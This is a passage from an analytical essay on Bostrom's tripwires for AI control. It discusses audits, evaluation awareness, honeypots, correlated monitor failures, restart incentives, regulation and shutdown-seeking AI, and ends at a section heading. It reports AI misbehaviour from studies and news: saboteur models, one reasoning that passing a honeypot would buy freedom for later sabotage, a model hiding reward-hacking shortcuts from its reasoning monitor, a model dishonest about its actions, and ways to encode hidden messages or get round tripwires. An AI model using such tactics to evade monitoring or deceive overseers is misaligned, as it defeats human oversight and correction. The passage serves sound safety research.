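Cywiński and colleagues also got their best results from outside the model. They trained one model to know the user's gender but deny knowing it, and they could see strong signs of the gender in its activations during the denials. But writing the start of the model's answer, with words like "My secret is:", and letting the model continue worked better. Ordinary users often can't do this, so testing from outside can still require more access than a chat window gives.

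Good results from internal access can also depend on knowing what to look for. In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026), the feature for a planted objective, such as promoting an invented dessert called Lunaria Mousse, ranked first in all six paired runs. The method ranked features by how differently they responded to text that showed the objective and text that did not, so it needed examples of both. A tripwire would have to detect a problem before anyone had such examples.

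Researchers also trained the secrets into all of these models, usually through brief additional training on a narrow subject. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that results vary with the training method and may not carry over to behavior that arises naturally. Narrow training can leave unusually clear traces in a model's activations, which would make content tripwires look more effective than they are.

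Transparency is also of little use if the trigger condition ignores the relevant information. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic without training them to hide it. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts of each model's behavior, and its scores for individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage. But its overall report and average scores exposed only one saboteur, because thousands of merely odd transcripts obscured the worst ones. A person who read the highest-scoring transcripts identified all three saboteurs, and cleared two harmless models, within two hours. A tripwire based on the average score would have missed two saboteurs, even though the auditor had flagged their sabotage in individual transcripts.

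### "Possibly without its knowledge"

The summary in *Superintelligence 13* says that tripwires test the system "without its knowledge." Bostrom's own wording includes "possibly", which is more accurate because some tripwires don't need secrecy. A detector on a network cable works even if the AI knows about it, as long as the AI can't bypass or disable it. An ability test also works on an AI that knows it is being tested, unless the AI deliberately scores low. A honeypot, however, stops working once the AI recognizes it.

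An AI may not know that people test AIs, how the tests work, or whether it is taking one right now. A model that has learned from the internet can hardly avoid learning that such tests exist, because people have been discussing them there for years. The design of a test is easier to hide, if the developers keep it out of the training data. Most research concerns whether a model can recognize a test while taking it.

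In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) showed nine models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked whether each came from a test. The best model reached an AUROC of 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise in *EvalDetectBench* with newer tests and 12 models. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors.

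The two studies used different transcripts and questions, so their scores aren't directly comparable. Li and colleagues chose the best questions for each model and found that a fixed set could understate a model's score by up to 0.08.

These figures measure what models can do when asked, not how often they consider unprompted whether they are being tested. Li and colleagues cite a finding by Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in a test in up to a third of some runs. They also cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which shows the rate of such remarks rising from 20 to 80 percent during training. The trend seems to have continued with Mythos 5.2. These counts are a lower limit, because a model may recognize a test without mentioning it.

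Recognizing a test doesn't always change what a model does. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested, and another that found recognizing a test and acting on it to be separate abilities. These findings are reassuring about many current test results, but much less so about a tripwire, which has to work on the rare model that has a reason to behave differently when tested.

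One of the saboteurs in the Anthropic audit reasoned this way. Someone claiming emergency authority told it to release another AI model without permission. In its written reasoning, the saboteur considered whether the request was real or a test, and noted that if it was a honeypot, refusing would build trust and might give it more freedom for sabotage later. It then checked the claimed authority, found that no such authority existed, and refused. A behavior tripwire would have recorded only good conduct, but anyone who read the reasoning could see that the saboteur intended betrayal.

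Testers can make tests more realistic, but they may not be able to tell whether they have succeeded. In 2026 an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of one model's alignment because the model seemed to recognize the test. Testers with access to a model's internal states can also try altering those states. The same review cites work by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently during tests and then adjusted its activations so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users. So a behavior tripwire that uses staged tests may come to need the same kind of transparency as a content tripwire.

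Honeypots still have some value if the AI recognizes many but not all of them. Suppose a dangerous AI recognizes 80 percent of honeypots and takes the bait in the rest. If its mistakes are independent, it has only an 11 percent chance (0.8^10) of getting past ten of them. But if all ten come from the same template, an AI that recognizes one will probably recognize the rest, so the other nine barely raise the chance of catching it.

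### Combining the three

The same problem arises when a project combines tripwires of different types. Suppose a behavior tripwire misses 20 percent of real dangers, an ability tripwire 30 percent and a content tripwire 10 percent. If the misses are independent, the chance that all three miss a given danger is 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.1, or 0.6 percent.

If there is also a 10 percent chance that a single cause defeats all three, and the earlier rates apply otherwise, the combined miss rate is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.006, or about 10.5 percent. That is more than 17 times the earlier 0.6 percent.

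Improving the individual tripwires barely helps at this point. Halving all three miss rates would lower the combined rate only from 10.5 to 10.1 percent, while halving the chance of the shared cause would lower it to 5.6 percent. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives a more extreme example. Ten safeguards that each fail 10 percent of the time will all fail in one case in ten billion if they are independent, and in one case in ten if their failures coincide perfectly.

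The tripwires could fail together for several reasons. An AI that recognizes tests can behave well around a honeypot and also underperform on an ability test. If it takes over the computer that collects the readings, it can stop all three tripwires from triggering. If the tripwires share a shutdown switch and that switch breaks, none of them can shut the AI down. The designers may also have built the whole system on the same false belief, as Anthropic and Irregular did when both thought their test machines were offline.

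An AI model used as a monitor may share the blind spots of the model it watches. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites evidence that the errors of different models become more correlated as the models get more capable, and that models acting as judges favor models similar to themselves. When Claude reviews the transcripts of other Claude models, as it did in Anthropic's search for further break-ins, it could overlook a problem because it has the same blind spot that led to the problem.

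High intelligence may be the most serious shared cause of failure. Turchin lists more than 50 measures for confining an AI, which he describes as mutually independent. He thinks that together they have a fairly good chance of containing a human-level AI, but he doesn't expect them to contain a superintelligence. A system that could work out what its makers were monitoring could look for a way around each measure, so the failures would no longer be independent.

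Different methods can still make up for each other's weaknesses. In *AuditBench*, some investigators received summaries from Petri, an automated tester. They identified models that gave in to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for investigators without the summaries. But they identified models that secretly put animal welfare first in only 37 runs, compared with 60 for investigators without the summaries. Running both kinds of investigation would have covered both behaviors well. Across all the behaviors, however, the investigators with summaries did slightly worse, because they relied on Petri's ideas and questioned the models much less themselves.

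Several tripwires therefore help a project more if none of them takes its evidence from another and each can stop the AI on its own. This setup also causes more false alarms. If each of three tripwires wrongly fires in 3 percent of harmless runs, and these errors are independent, about 9 percent of harmless runs will end in a shutdown.

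## What a project does after a tripwire fires

After a shutdown, people have to decide whether to repair and restart the machine or give up the project. Bostrom thinks the value of a tripwire depends critically on how they react.

Danaher's summary for IEET reports a worry that developers will grow impatient if tripwires keep interrupting them, and will undo the protection. Bostrom's own wording is stricter, because it applies even to the first alarm. He writes that "no safety has been gained" if impatient programmers or managers simply switch the system back on, or if they make "some token modification" that keeps the tripwire from firing on the next run.

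If the project restarts the AI unchanged, the AI gets another try against the same tripwire. If the tripwire catches 90 percent of attempts and the project restarts the AI after every catch, the chance that at least one of seven attempts gets through is 52 percent (1 − 0.9^7). A token modification weakens the tripwire itself. This is harder to notice because the tripwire then stays silent, just as it would after a real repair, whereas after an unchanged restart it will probably fire again.

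### False alarms and impatience

Frequent false alarms can make even careful people impatient. Suppose a tripwire runs 1,000 checks a day and gives one false alarm per 1,000 checks. The project then has about one needless shutdown a day. If the AI makes a real attempt once in 1,000 days, only about one alarm in 1,000 is real. A programmer who restarted the AI after every alarm without investigating could go nearly three years before making a mistake.

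The shutdowns also delay the project. If each one takes four hours to investigate, the project loses a sixth of its running time, or a month in every six, which is a lot in the current AI industry. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

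The shutdowns may still be worth the money. If each costs $100,000, the project spends about $100 million on needless shutdowns for every real attempt. That is a fair price if the attempt would have had more than a 1 percent chance of causing $10 billion in damage, the low end of the catastrophes Karnofsky had in mind. But the project pays for all the shutdowns, while other people would suffer most of the damage.

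This is the first of Bostrom's two principal-agent problems, the one between a sponsor and its developers. He warns that projects that have tight budgets or believe they are in a close race may skimp on procedural safeguards. A tripwire can help control the machine only if somebody also controls the people who can switch it back on.

A project can weaken the temptation by reducing false alarms, for example by shutting the AI down only when two detectors agree. Suppose the project runs 1,000 checks a day, each detector gives a false alarm once per 1,000 checks, and their errors are independent. Both will then give a false alarm on the same check only about once in 1,000 days. If each catches 90 percent of real attempts, both will catch 81 percent, so the project would miss 19 percent instead of 10. If real attempts also happen about once in 1,000 days, nearly half of all alarms would be real,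 and people would have good reason to take them seriously.

A less disruptive response to each alarm also helps. Mowshowitz reports in *Gemini 4 Argon*, his review of that model's safety report, that Google's monitors alert a dedicated response team. People can tolerate far more false alarms if each one takes an hour of somebody's attention and the AI keeps running, though a real attempt also continues during that hour.

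### The restart calculation

Suppose a project builds 1,000 variants of its AI, and 200 of them are dangerous. The tripwire catches 90 percent of the dangerous ones and never fires on a safe one. All 800 safe variants pass, along with 20 dangerous ones, so about 2.4 percent of the variants that pass are dangerous.

Suppose the programmers respond to alarms with two patches, each of which halves the tripwire's detection rate without making any variant safer. The tripwire now catches 22.5 percent of the dangerous variants, or 45 out of 200. The other 155 pass along with the 800 safe ones, so about 16 percent of the variants that pass are dangerous, compared with 20 percent if there were no tripwire. The two patches have undone more than three quarters of the protection, although the tripwire still fires occasionally.

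The calculation assumes that a patch changes only the detection rate, whereas a genuine repair would reduce the share of dangerous variants. It also assumes that there are no false alarms. False alarms do harm by making people want the patches, but they hardly change the result: if the tripwire also stopped 3 percent of the safe variants, the first figure would rise only from 2.4 to 2.5 percent.

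Each variant also takes the test only once. Three tests would reduce the 2.4 percent to 0.025 percent if the misses were random. But a variant that passes by imitating a safe one will probably pass all three. The commenter in *Making your mental contents look innocuous while maintaining their semantic content* made this argument about safety tests in general.

The 16 percent applies to a new variant that has never set off the tripwire, but a project deciding on a restart usually has a system that just did. If there are no false alarms, that system was certainly dangerous, and after a token modification it still is, whether or not it passes. Suppose instead that the programmers honestly try to repair the system and have an even chance of making it safe. The table compares the two cases.

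| Share of dangerous systems the tripwire catches | Chance that a new variant is dangerous if it passes | Chance that a repaired system is dangerous if it passes |
|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 2.4 percent | 9 percent |
| 45 percent | 12 percent | 35 percent |
| 22.5 percent | 16 percent | 44 percent |

Even with the tripwire at full strength, a repaired system that passes is almost four times as likely to be dangerous as a new variant that passes. A project should therefore demand more evidence before a restart than before a first run, even though impatient people will want to demand less.

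Programmers can find out whether a patch has weakened the tripwire by testing the tripwire on systems they know to be dangerous, such as the saboteurs that Anthropic's researchers trained for their audit. If the tripwire caught 90 percent of these systems before the patch and catches 45 percent afterwards, it is much less reassuring when it doesn't fire, even if the programmers didn't mean to weaken it.

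### Google's accidental penalty

A project can also weaken a tripwire by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to a model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a high score in training without doing the task as intended.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. During the run, words related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26 percent more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent at the start to 36.4 percent by the end.

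Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, and the number grew in line with those features, to 126. It would have mentioned 89 of them at the start and 80 at the end, while the unmentioned ones rose from 11 to 46. Counting only the mentioned shortcuts would have shown a fall of about a tenth, although the total rose by about a quarter. Counting hacking words would have shown an even larger fall.

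A model can avoid a penalty on what it writes by giving up the shortcut or by no longer mentioning it. It loses the points the shortcut earned if it gives the shortcut up, but few or no points if it only stops mentioning it. Training strengthens whatever scores best, so it tends to remove the mentions and leave the shortcut. Google also looked at a comparable run in which it had kept the penalty from reaching the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in the other run.

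This has the same effect as a token modification. If a monitor caught every shortcut the model mentioned and no others, its detection rate would have fallen from 88.8 to 63.6 percent. With that lower rate in the restart calculation, the chance that a new variant is dangerous, given that it passed, rises from 2.7 to 8.3 percent.

Google noticed the problem because it could also look at the solutions. From the reasoning alone, the run would have seemed a success. Projects don't always have a second measure. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier model, is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and that nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark for it did not exist.

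Google's policy, as Mowshowitz quotes it, is to avoid training directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal. Instead, Google uses the alarms to make its training environments harder to exploit. For instance, if a model finds a way to pass a programming test without solving the problem, engineers can fix the test. Changing the AI's surroundings is one of the repairs Bostrom recommends, and it leaves the tripwire as sensitive as before. But it removes only the shortcuts that somebody has found, and the model may keep searching for others.

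Mowshowitz also thinks indirect pressure may be making written reasoning harder to monitor. If a company discards every model that sets off its monitor, it selects for models that avoid the monitor, even if it never uses the monitor in training.

### Promises to stop

In September 2026, OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for the following days or weeks, because of concerns from its own researchers. Anews' *OpenAI scraps release of newest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the model was not always honest about what it had done, pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe. The announcement came at an inconvenient time, one day before the company's annual developer conference, where it usually launches new models.

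Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said such a fault is hard to repair because a model should stay within the limits of its task without giving up whenever it runs into difficulty. A thorough repair might make the model less useful, so a company with customers waiting has a reason to settle for a partial one.

OpenAI's managers chose to stop, but other managers with the same test results might have gone ahead. A commitment made in advance is supposed to decide whether to stop before anyone has a launch date to protect. Anthropic had made commitments to pause even if its competitors did not, but it dropped them in February 2026. It argued that if one developer paused while less careful ones kept going, the world could end up less safe.

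The notes in *Superintelligence 13* raised this problem in 2014. Tripwires, boxing and stunting seem mainly to stall an AI, and a less careful project can then overtake the one using them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei still called a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable. He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. He wrote that if Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, "we would stop."

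Critics of the change can reply that a promise to stop is useful only when the company would lose something by stopping. A company that drops the promise because its competitors are close abandons it in the situation it was meant for. Amodei's remaining promise also depends on what Anthropic believes, and outsiders can't check that the way they could check a test score against a threshold. Mowshowitz complains that the three biggest companies increasingly run a variety of tests and then decide how things look overall. He finds their decisions reasonable so far, but says that "no one is willing to commit to anything." In his view, this approach works in a company with a strong safety culture and fails completely in one that only wants to appear safe.

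The argument about competitors is much stronger against a general pause than against a pause for one faulty system. If every company is building similar AI, one company's pause may do little to reduce the overall risk. But if a particular AI has just tried to break out, leaving it switched off prevents whatever it would have done next, however fast competitors move. Their progress is a reason to hurry with the repair, but it doesn't make the AI safer to restart. So a company could reasonably refuse to promise a general pause and still promise never to restart a system after an alarm until it had found and fixed the cause.

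Someone would still have to enforce that promise. In his paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Karnofsky discusses where to set the thresholds and leaves enforcement, transparency and accountability to others.

### Who holds the power to restart

Anthropic postponed training its next model to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights. According to Freedom Bunker, no incident prompted the delay, and the company will extend it if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic therefore chose to delay, set the conditions for ending the delay, and will judge whether it has met them.

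Amodei wants the law to take over part of this role. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) lists his proposals. Independent testers would examine advanced models, and the government could block the ones it considered unsafe. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with about as much access as employees. Companies might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop a more advanced successor, and a qualified agency could extend the wait.

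The waiting period differs from a tripwire because it applies to every powerful new model, whether or not anything has gone wrong. It needs no sensor and can't give a false alarm, but it ends on schedule even if the review is unfinished. A review as long as METR's, about 77 days, would not fit into the 14 days that Anthropic currently requires of itself, or into 60 days, and would only just fit into 90. The agency's power to extend the wait is therefore the important part, because it lets somebody outside the company say that the model isn't ready.

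The embedded evaluators could help detect token modifications. An outsider who sees only the restarted system can't easily tell a repair from a patch that just stops the tripwire from firing, but someone with an employee's access could read the change and rerun the old tests. If the rules gave the evaluators no vote on the restart, though, they could only report what they found.

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's plan has been poorly received outside Anthropic. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objects that it has a single point of failure, the regulator. In remarks that Freedom Bunker reports, he argues that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but says nothing about aligning the officials who would have power over it. Le Pogam also expects the leading companies to write the rules and shut out newcomers. Representative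 Greg Casar, by contrast, wants to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, and some safety experts think the plan would not stop the most dangerous advances.

Le Pogam's first objection depends on whether the regulator could restart an AI alone. Suppose the company and an outside reviewer both have to agree. If the reviewer carelessly approves everything, the company's decision stands, as it would without a reviewer. If each wrongly approves 20 percent of dangerous restarts, and their mistakes are independent, together they approve only 4 percent. Requiring both to agree also delays more safe restarts. If each wrongly refuses 10 percent of these, 19 percent will be refused by at least one of them.

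The objection about newcomers is harder to answer because a wrong refusal could ruin a small company. amuseonx, in *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, compares the situation to bridge inspections. If only three firms may inspect bridges, each appointment takes nine months, and rejected engineers never learn why, the shortage of inspectors works like a ban on building. Reviewers who decide on restarts should therefore have a deadline and have to give reasons, and there should be enough of them to do the work.

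The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would have the Department of Commerce license private organizations to judge whether a developer's safety plan is adequate, including for AI that the developer uses internally. Only companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire one of these organizations, so most newcomers would be exempt. Another member of Congress, Josh Gottheimer, wants the government to review the most advanced models itself. A private reviewer may be faster, but it has a reason to please the developers that hire it, so the bill includes rules on conflicts of interest.

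For now, the companies still decide whether to restart a project. A White House order of June 2026 asks them to give the government access to new models up to 30 days before a wider release. AI Central notes in *Free to Build* (2026) that this is voluntary and that the companies still control what they build and when they ship it. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others later signed an accord at the White House, pledging stronger internal controls and monitoring. That accord is also voluntary, according to *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet's most advanced model yet* (Hindustan Times).

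## Why Bostrom treated tripwires as backups

Bostrom would not want companies to rely on tripwires alone, even if they responded perfectly to every alarm. He thinks tripwires can give some temporary protection while a project develops its AI. In principle, the project could also use them once the AI is in operation, particularly if it keeps the AI in a box. But he considers it very doubtful that tripwires could constrain a full superintelligence, because people would struggle to be sure that it could not subvert whatever tripwires humans devised.

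Bostrom argues that nobody could be confident tripwires would work, which is reason enough not to rely on them alone. He does not claim that they would certainly fail.

### The argument in four claims

The case for treating tripwires as backups comes down to four claims:

1. A superintelligence may find a way around any tripwire that people devise.
2. People could not assure themselves that it hadn't.
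3. The protection depends on how people respond to an alarm.
4. Stopping an AI does not make it safe to use.

If all four are right, something else has to do most of the work, and in the end that has to be motivation selection.

Bostrom never lists the claims like this. He makes the first two in a single sentence and the third in his warning about impatient programmers. The fourth is a reconstruction. He doesn't apply it to tripwires in particular, but he opens a later chapter, on giving an AI values, by calling capability control temporary and auxiliary at best. Unless people plan to keep superintelligence confined forever, he writes, they will have to master motivation selection. Shortform's *How to Control AI*, a summary of his views, likewise explains that he emphasizes good ultimate motives because other controls are temporary. In his summary for IEET, Danaher draws the practical conclusion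 that tripwires are useful mainly during development and alongside other methods.

The first two claims are distinct, though easy to confuse. A tripwire might hold against a superintelligence even if nobody could know that it would. Relying on it would still be unwise, just as a railway company shouldn't send a train over a bridge that nobody has inspected, even if the bridge is sound.

The claim about human responses applies to much more than tripwires. Managers can also ignore a worrying test of an AI's values, or skip the test because a competitor is close. But if motivation selection succeeded, the AI would be safe even if an impatient manager switched it back on. A tripwire doesn't make the AI any less dangerous, and people must decide again whether to restart it each time the tripwire fires.

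### Walls, fuses and power cuts

Intelligence helps more with some obstacles than with others. A superintelligence might persuade a guard to open a door, but persuasion has no effect on a concrete wall. "Thinking Inside the Box" (2012), a paper on oracle AI, uses this point to argue for simple, inert barriers, which give an intelligent system little to exploit. Similarly, the best chess program in the world, left with only its king, will lose to an opponent who has a king and queen and knows the standard checkmate.

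Some tripwires can be as simple as a fuse, a thin piece of metal that melts when too much current flows through it. A project could power its AI through one, so that the AI would shut down if it drew more electricity than expected. The fuse would work without any software that the AI could hack or an operator it could persuade.

A fuse can detect too much current, but it would never blow because an AI misled people through its ordinary answers. A useful AI has to communicate with somebody, because completely isolating a superintelligence would mean giving up its benefits, as Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) point out in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. Catching subtler signs of danger requires more complicated detectors, which give the AI more to exploit.

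The chess player with the queen also knows every legal move, but nobody has a list of every possible action in the physical world. So a simple tripwire might well hold on the one channel it covers, even against a superintelligence, but that doesn't help much if the AI can use another channel.

Brian Clegg's review makes a similar appeal to simplicity when it suggests shutting down the power station, but the idea is much older. Wilks (2019), a Gresham College lecture, quotes Alan Turing's 1951 remark that people might keep thinking machines subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments." Turing added that people should still feel greatly humbled.

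Bostrom answered this objection in a TED talk, where he said that shutting a system off is not necessarily easy once people have grown dependent on it, according to IBTimes UK's *AI expert Nick Bostrom*. One participant in the reading group for *Superintelligence 13* imagined that stopping an AI that had already spread would take a global blackout lasting days, years of financial depression and millions of deaths.

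Dependence on an AI raises how much evidence people need before a shutdown makes sense. Suppose an AI might do $10 billion of damage and cutting the power would prevent it. If cutting the power costs $10 million, it is worthwhile once the chance of damage exceeds 0.1 percent. If the economy has come to rely on the AI and cutting the power costs $1 billion, the chance has to exceed 10 percent. A deceptive AI could then avoid a shutdown just by keeping people's estimate of that chance below 10 percent.

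Clegg is therefore right about a prototype in a laboratory, where cutting the power does little harm. The argument gets weaker as the AI becomes more useful, and it doesn't work at all once the AI has copied itself to computers that people can't find.

### Layered defense

Nuclear power plants have several layers of protection so that the failure of one doesn't lead to disaster. Turchin proposes doing the same for AI. If this worked, people could be confident in the whole system even if they had doubts about each tripwire.

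In his simplified account of a reactor, the design makes a runaway reaction hard to start, for instance by using only slightly enriched uranium. If detectors register one anyway, emergency rods drop into the reactor to stop it. If the rods fail, further systems limit the damage, such as backup generators that keep the coolant moving. The last protection is a concrete building far from large cities.

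Turchin's system for AI has four corresponding levels. The first is an AI designed to fail safely. The second limits the AI's ability to improve itself and monitors it for a treacherous turn, so most tripwires belong there. The third is the box, and the fourth is a set of last resorts in the outside world, such as starting a second AI to stop the first.

Measures that usually fail can still be useful in combination. Turchin counts about 30 ways to confine an AI and supposes that each fails 90 percent of the time. The chance that all of them fail would then be 0.9^30, or about 4 percent.

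Thirty measures that hardly ever work can achieve this result only if their failures are independent. That is unlikely with a superintelligence because, unlike the neutrons in a reactor, it could look for gaps in the defenses.

Reactor engineers also have better estimates of the failure rates they multiply, because they can test parts thousands of times and learn from many small accidents. A project could measure how often a tripwire fails against a superintelligence only by testing it on one. Turchin quotes a warning from earlier work on containment that tests of whether testing is safe may themselves be unsafe.

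Adding more layers of protection doesn't help if none of them can detect the danger. Turchin borrows an example from the science fiction writer Stanisław Lem, in which an AI changes the composition of toothpaste because it has calculated that this will reduce human fertility and solve ecological problems in the long run. The AI doesn't try to escape and has no hidden plan to turn on its makers. A safety device can also cause harm. At Chernobyl, the tips of the emergency rods briefly sped up the reaction that the rods were meant to stop.

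Turchin also recommends using a powerful AI as rarely as possible. If each use has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophic error, a project that uses the AI 1,000 times has about a 90 percent chance of avoiding one. That chance falls to 37 percent after 10,000 uses and to almost zero after 100,000. Such protection is therefore temporary, because a small failure rate that is acceptable for a short project becomes unacceptable if the project never ends.

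Turchin's view is close to Bostrom's, since he wants the layers to prevent a roughly human-level AI from ever becoming a superintelligence. He also warns that good containment may encourage riskier experiments, just as helmets can make riders go faster.

### The undecidability of containment

Alfonseca and colleagues argue that human limitations are not the only reason for the doubt about superintelligence. They prove that no program can decide, for every program and every input, whether running that program on that input will harm people.

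Their proof builds on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Turing showed in 1936 that no general method can solve it. Suppose a program called Halt always gave the right answer. Somebody could then write a program called Contrary, which takes the code of any program and uses Halt to check whether that program would stop if it received its own code as input. Contrary then does the opposite, running forever if Halt's answer is "stops" and stopping if it is "runs forever."

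When Contrary is given its own code, it runs forever if Halt predicts that it will stop, and stops if Halt predicts that it will run forever. Halt is wrong either way, so no program can always predict correctly whether a program will stop.

To get from halting to harm, suppose a program Harm(R, D) could always tell whether program R, given input D, would harm people. Take any program T with any input I, and build a new program that does two things:

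1. It runs T on I, in isolation from the outside world.
2. If T stops, it does something that harms people.

The new program harms people if and only if T stops. Running Harm on it would therefore reveal whether T stops, so Harm could solve the halting problem for every program. Since that is impossible, Harm cannot exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could simulate any program, and conclude that no algorithm can solve containment in general. Their strict definition of containment requires a control system to block an AI whenever it would do harm and let it run whenever it wouldn't.

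The theorem is correct, but a project needs to check only one particular system, not every possible program, and people can settle many particular cases. For example, a program that adds two numbers and prints the result will clearly stop. A cautious checker could also approve only the programs it can prove harmless and reject all the others, including many harmless ones. Such a checker is consistent with the theorem, although it might reject everything a company wanted to run.

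The busy beaver problem, which Alfonseca and colleagues use as an illustration, shows how much people can achieve case by case. It asks which simple machine of a given size writes the most symbols before stopping, and it is undecidable in general. In 2021, about 40 machines with five internal states were still unresolved. People believed these machines would run forever but could not prove it. In 2024, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof, although there is still no general method.

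A tripwire also doesn't have to predict everything. The difficulty in the proof is that nobody can tell whether T will ever stop. A monitor could let the program run and cut the power when the program reached the harmful step, or after an hour. The monitor would still have to recognize the harmful step in time, which can be very hard, but the theorem doesn't show that it is impossible.

Alfonseca and colleagues concede that approximate checks could make the error rate as small as desired, though never zero. They also note that engineers already verify restricted kinds of programs, such as those for train scheduling, and that people use smartphones every day without a proof that no app will start a nuclear war. But they doubt that either kind of safety carries over to a superintelligence, which would take the state of the whole world as input and could adapt in unexpected ways.

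That doubt is reasonable, but it comes from how capable and adaptable a superintelligence would be, a reason Bostrom had already given without a theorem. The mathematics also gives no grounds for preferring motivation selection. Rice's theorem, a related result, shows that no program can decide for every program whether it has a given nontrivial behavioral property. If no universal checker can determine whether a program never harms people, none can determine whether it always acts on good values either.

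### Useful work from a constrained AI

Even a tripwire that caught every danger would leave the project with an AI it had to keep switching off. In *Superintelligence 13*, Katja Grace compares capability control to slowing down AI research, which helps in the short term while people look for a solution but doesn't provide one.

Grace suspected this might be too pessimistic. A constrained AI could be almost as useful as an unconstrained one that shared its makers' goals, or could at least help people reach a more stable situation. She pointed to a scheme by the researcher Paul Christiano for getting an unfriendly AI to solve certain problems safely.

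The obvious candidates are problems whose answers are much easier to check than to find. If an untrusted AI claims to have found the factors of a huge number, anyone with a computer can multiply them in a fraction of a second. A simple program can also check proofs if the AI writes them in a suitable form. Turchin suggests asking an oracle AI once for the code of a narrow program that searches for life-extending drugs, instead of consulting the oracle repeatedly. People would still have to check that the code did only what they asked for.

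Even a correct answer can carry extra information. If a theorem has 1,024 acceptable proofs, the AI's choice among them can encode 10 bits, since 2^10 is 1,024. That is too little to make an argument, but over thousands of proofs it could add up to a message. A project could reduce the risk by asking for the shortest proof, if it could check which one was shortest.

A participant in Grace's group proposed making the AI stop regularly instead of waiting for signs of danger. The AI would stop and wait for instructions as soon as it was 99.95 percent sure that it had improved on its objective by at least 1 percent. If it stopped promptly each time, it would take about 70 rounds to double the quantity it was trying to increase, and people could inspect its work after each one. The participant granted that the AI might plan ahead for later rounds. It might also use a lot of resources to become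 99.95 percent sure.

Stopping an AI doesn't make it safe to use, but before the stop, a constrained AI could do valuable work on problems with checkable answers. A tripwire could guard against some of its attempts to do anything else. People would most like help with how to give a superintelligence good values, since that would end the stalling Grace describes, but nobody can check an answer to that problem with a simple calculation such as multiplying two numbers.

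Relying on control alone also faces a moral objection. Elgaard argues that any control method should leave a superintelligence the chance to develop into a moral agent, and that denying it that chance would be a grave mistake that people probably couldn't undo. A tripwire that fired at every change in an AI's final values might also prevent changes for the better.

### AIs that seek shutdown

Everything so far assumes that the AI would rather keep running. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose instead making shutdown its only final goal. Its makers would then set up obstacles to shutdown that it could overcome only with a dangerous ability.

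For example, a project worried about hacking could put the shutdown button in a safe with a cryptographic lock. The AI can't open the safe, so it completes tasks for people in exchange for access to the button. If it learns to hack, it opens the safe and presses the button. To guard against unwanted internet access, the project could store the shutdown instructions on a website.

A shutdown-seeking AI is a difficult case for Bostrom because greater intelligence makes its tripwire more likely to fire. An ordinary AI gets better at disabling the tripwire as it becomes a better hacker, but a shutdown-seeking AI has no reason to disable it because it wants the tripwire to work. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, calls the AI an eager participant in its own tripwire and describes the approach as a combination of capability control and motivational control.

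Shutdown also has an advantage over most other goals, because an AI that has shut down can't keep acting to confirm that it succeeded. An AI that wants to make 1,000 paperclips can never be completely sure that it has made them, so it may go on counting them and acquiring resources to make certain. Goldstein and Robinson also point out that an AI can hardly believe by mistake that it no longer exists.

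Turchin describes a similar trick in which the makers hide a string of numbers that gives the AI its maximum possible reward. An AI that found the string would have no more reward to gain and would stop. But Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the 2012 paper, objected that the AI might first create helpers to protect it while it enjoyed the reward. A permanently shut-down AI would have much less to protect, though it might still create helpers beforehand to prevent anyone from restarting it.

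Conitzer's version has two nested sandboxes. The AI can break out of the inner sandbox as soon as it has any ability that would worry its makers, and the shutdown button is just outside that sandbox. The outer sandbox is as strong as possible. To cover the ability to manipulate people, the inner sandbox could contain puzzles about how people think, if solving them is easier than manipulating a real person. The AI would also have a secondary goal of being helpful, which it would pursue if it couldn't reach the button.

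#### Misbehaving to get switched off

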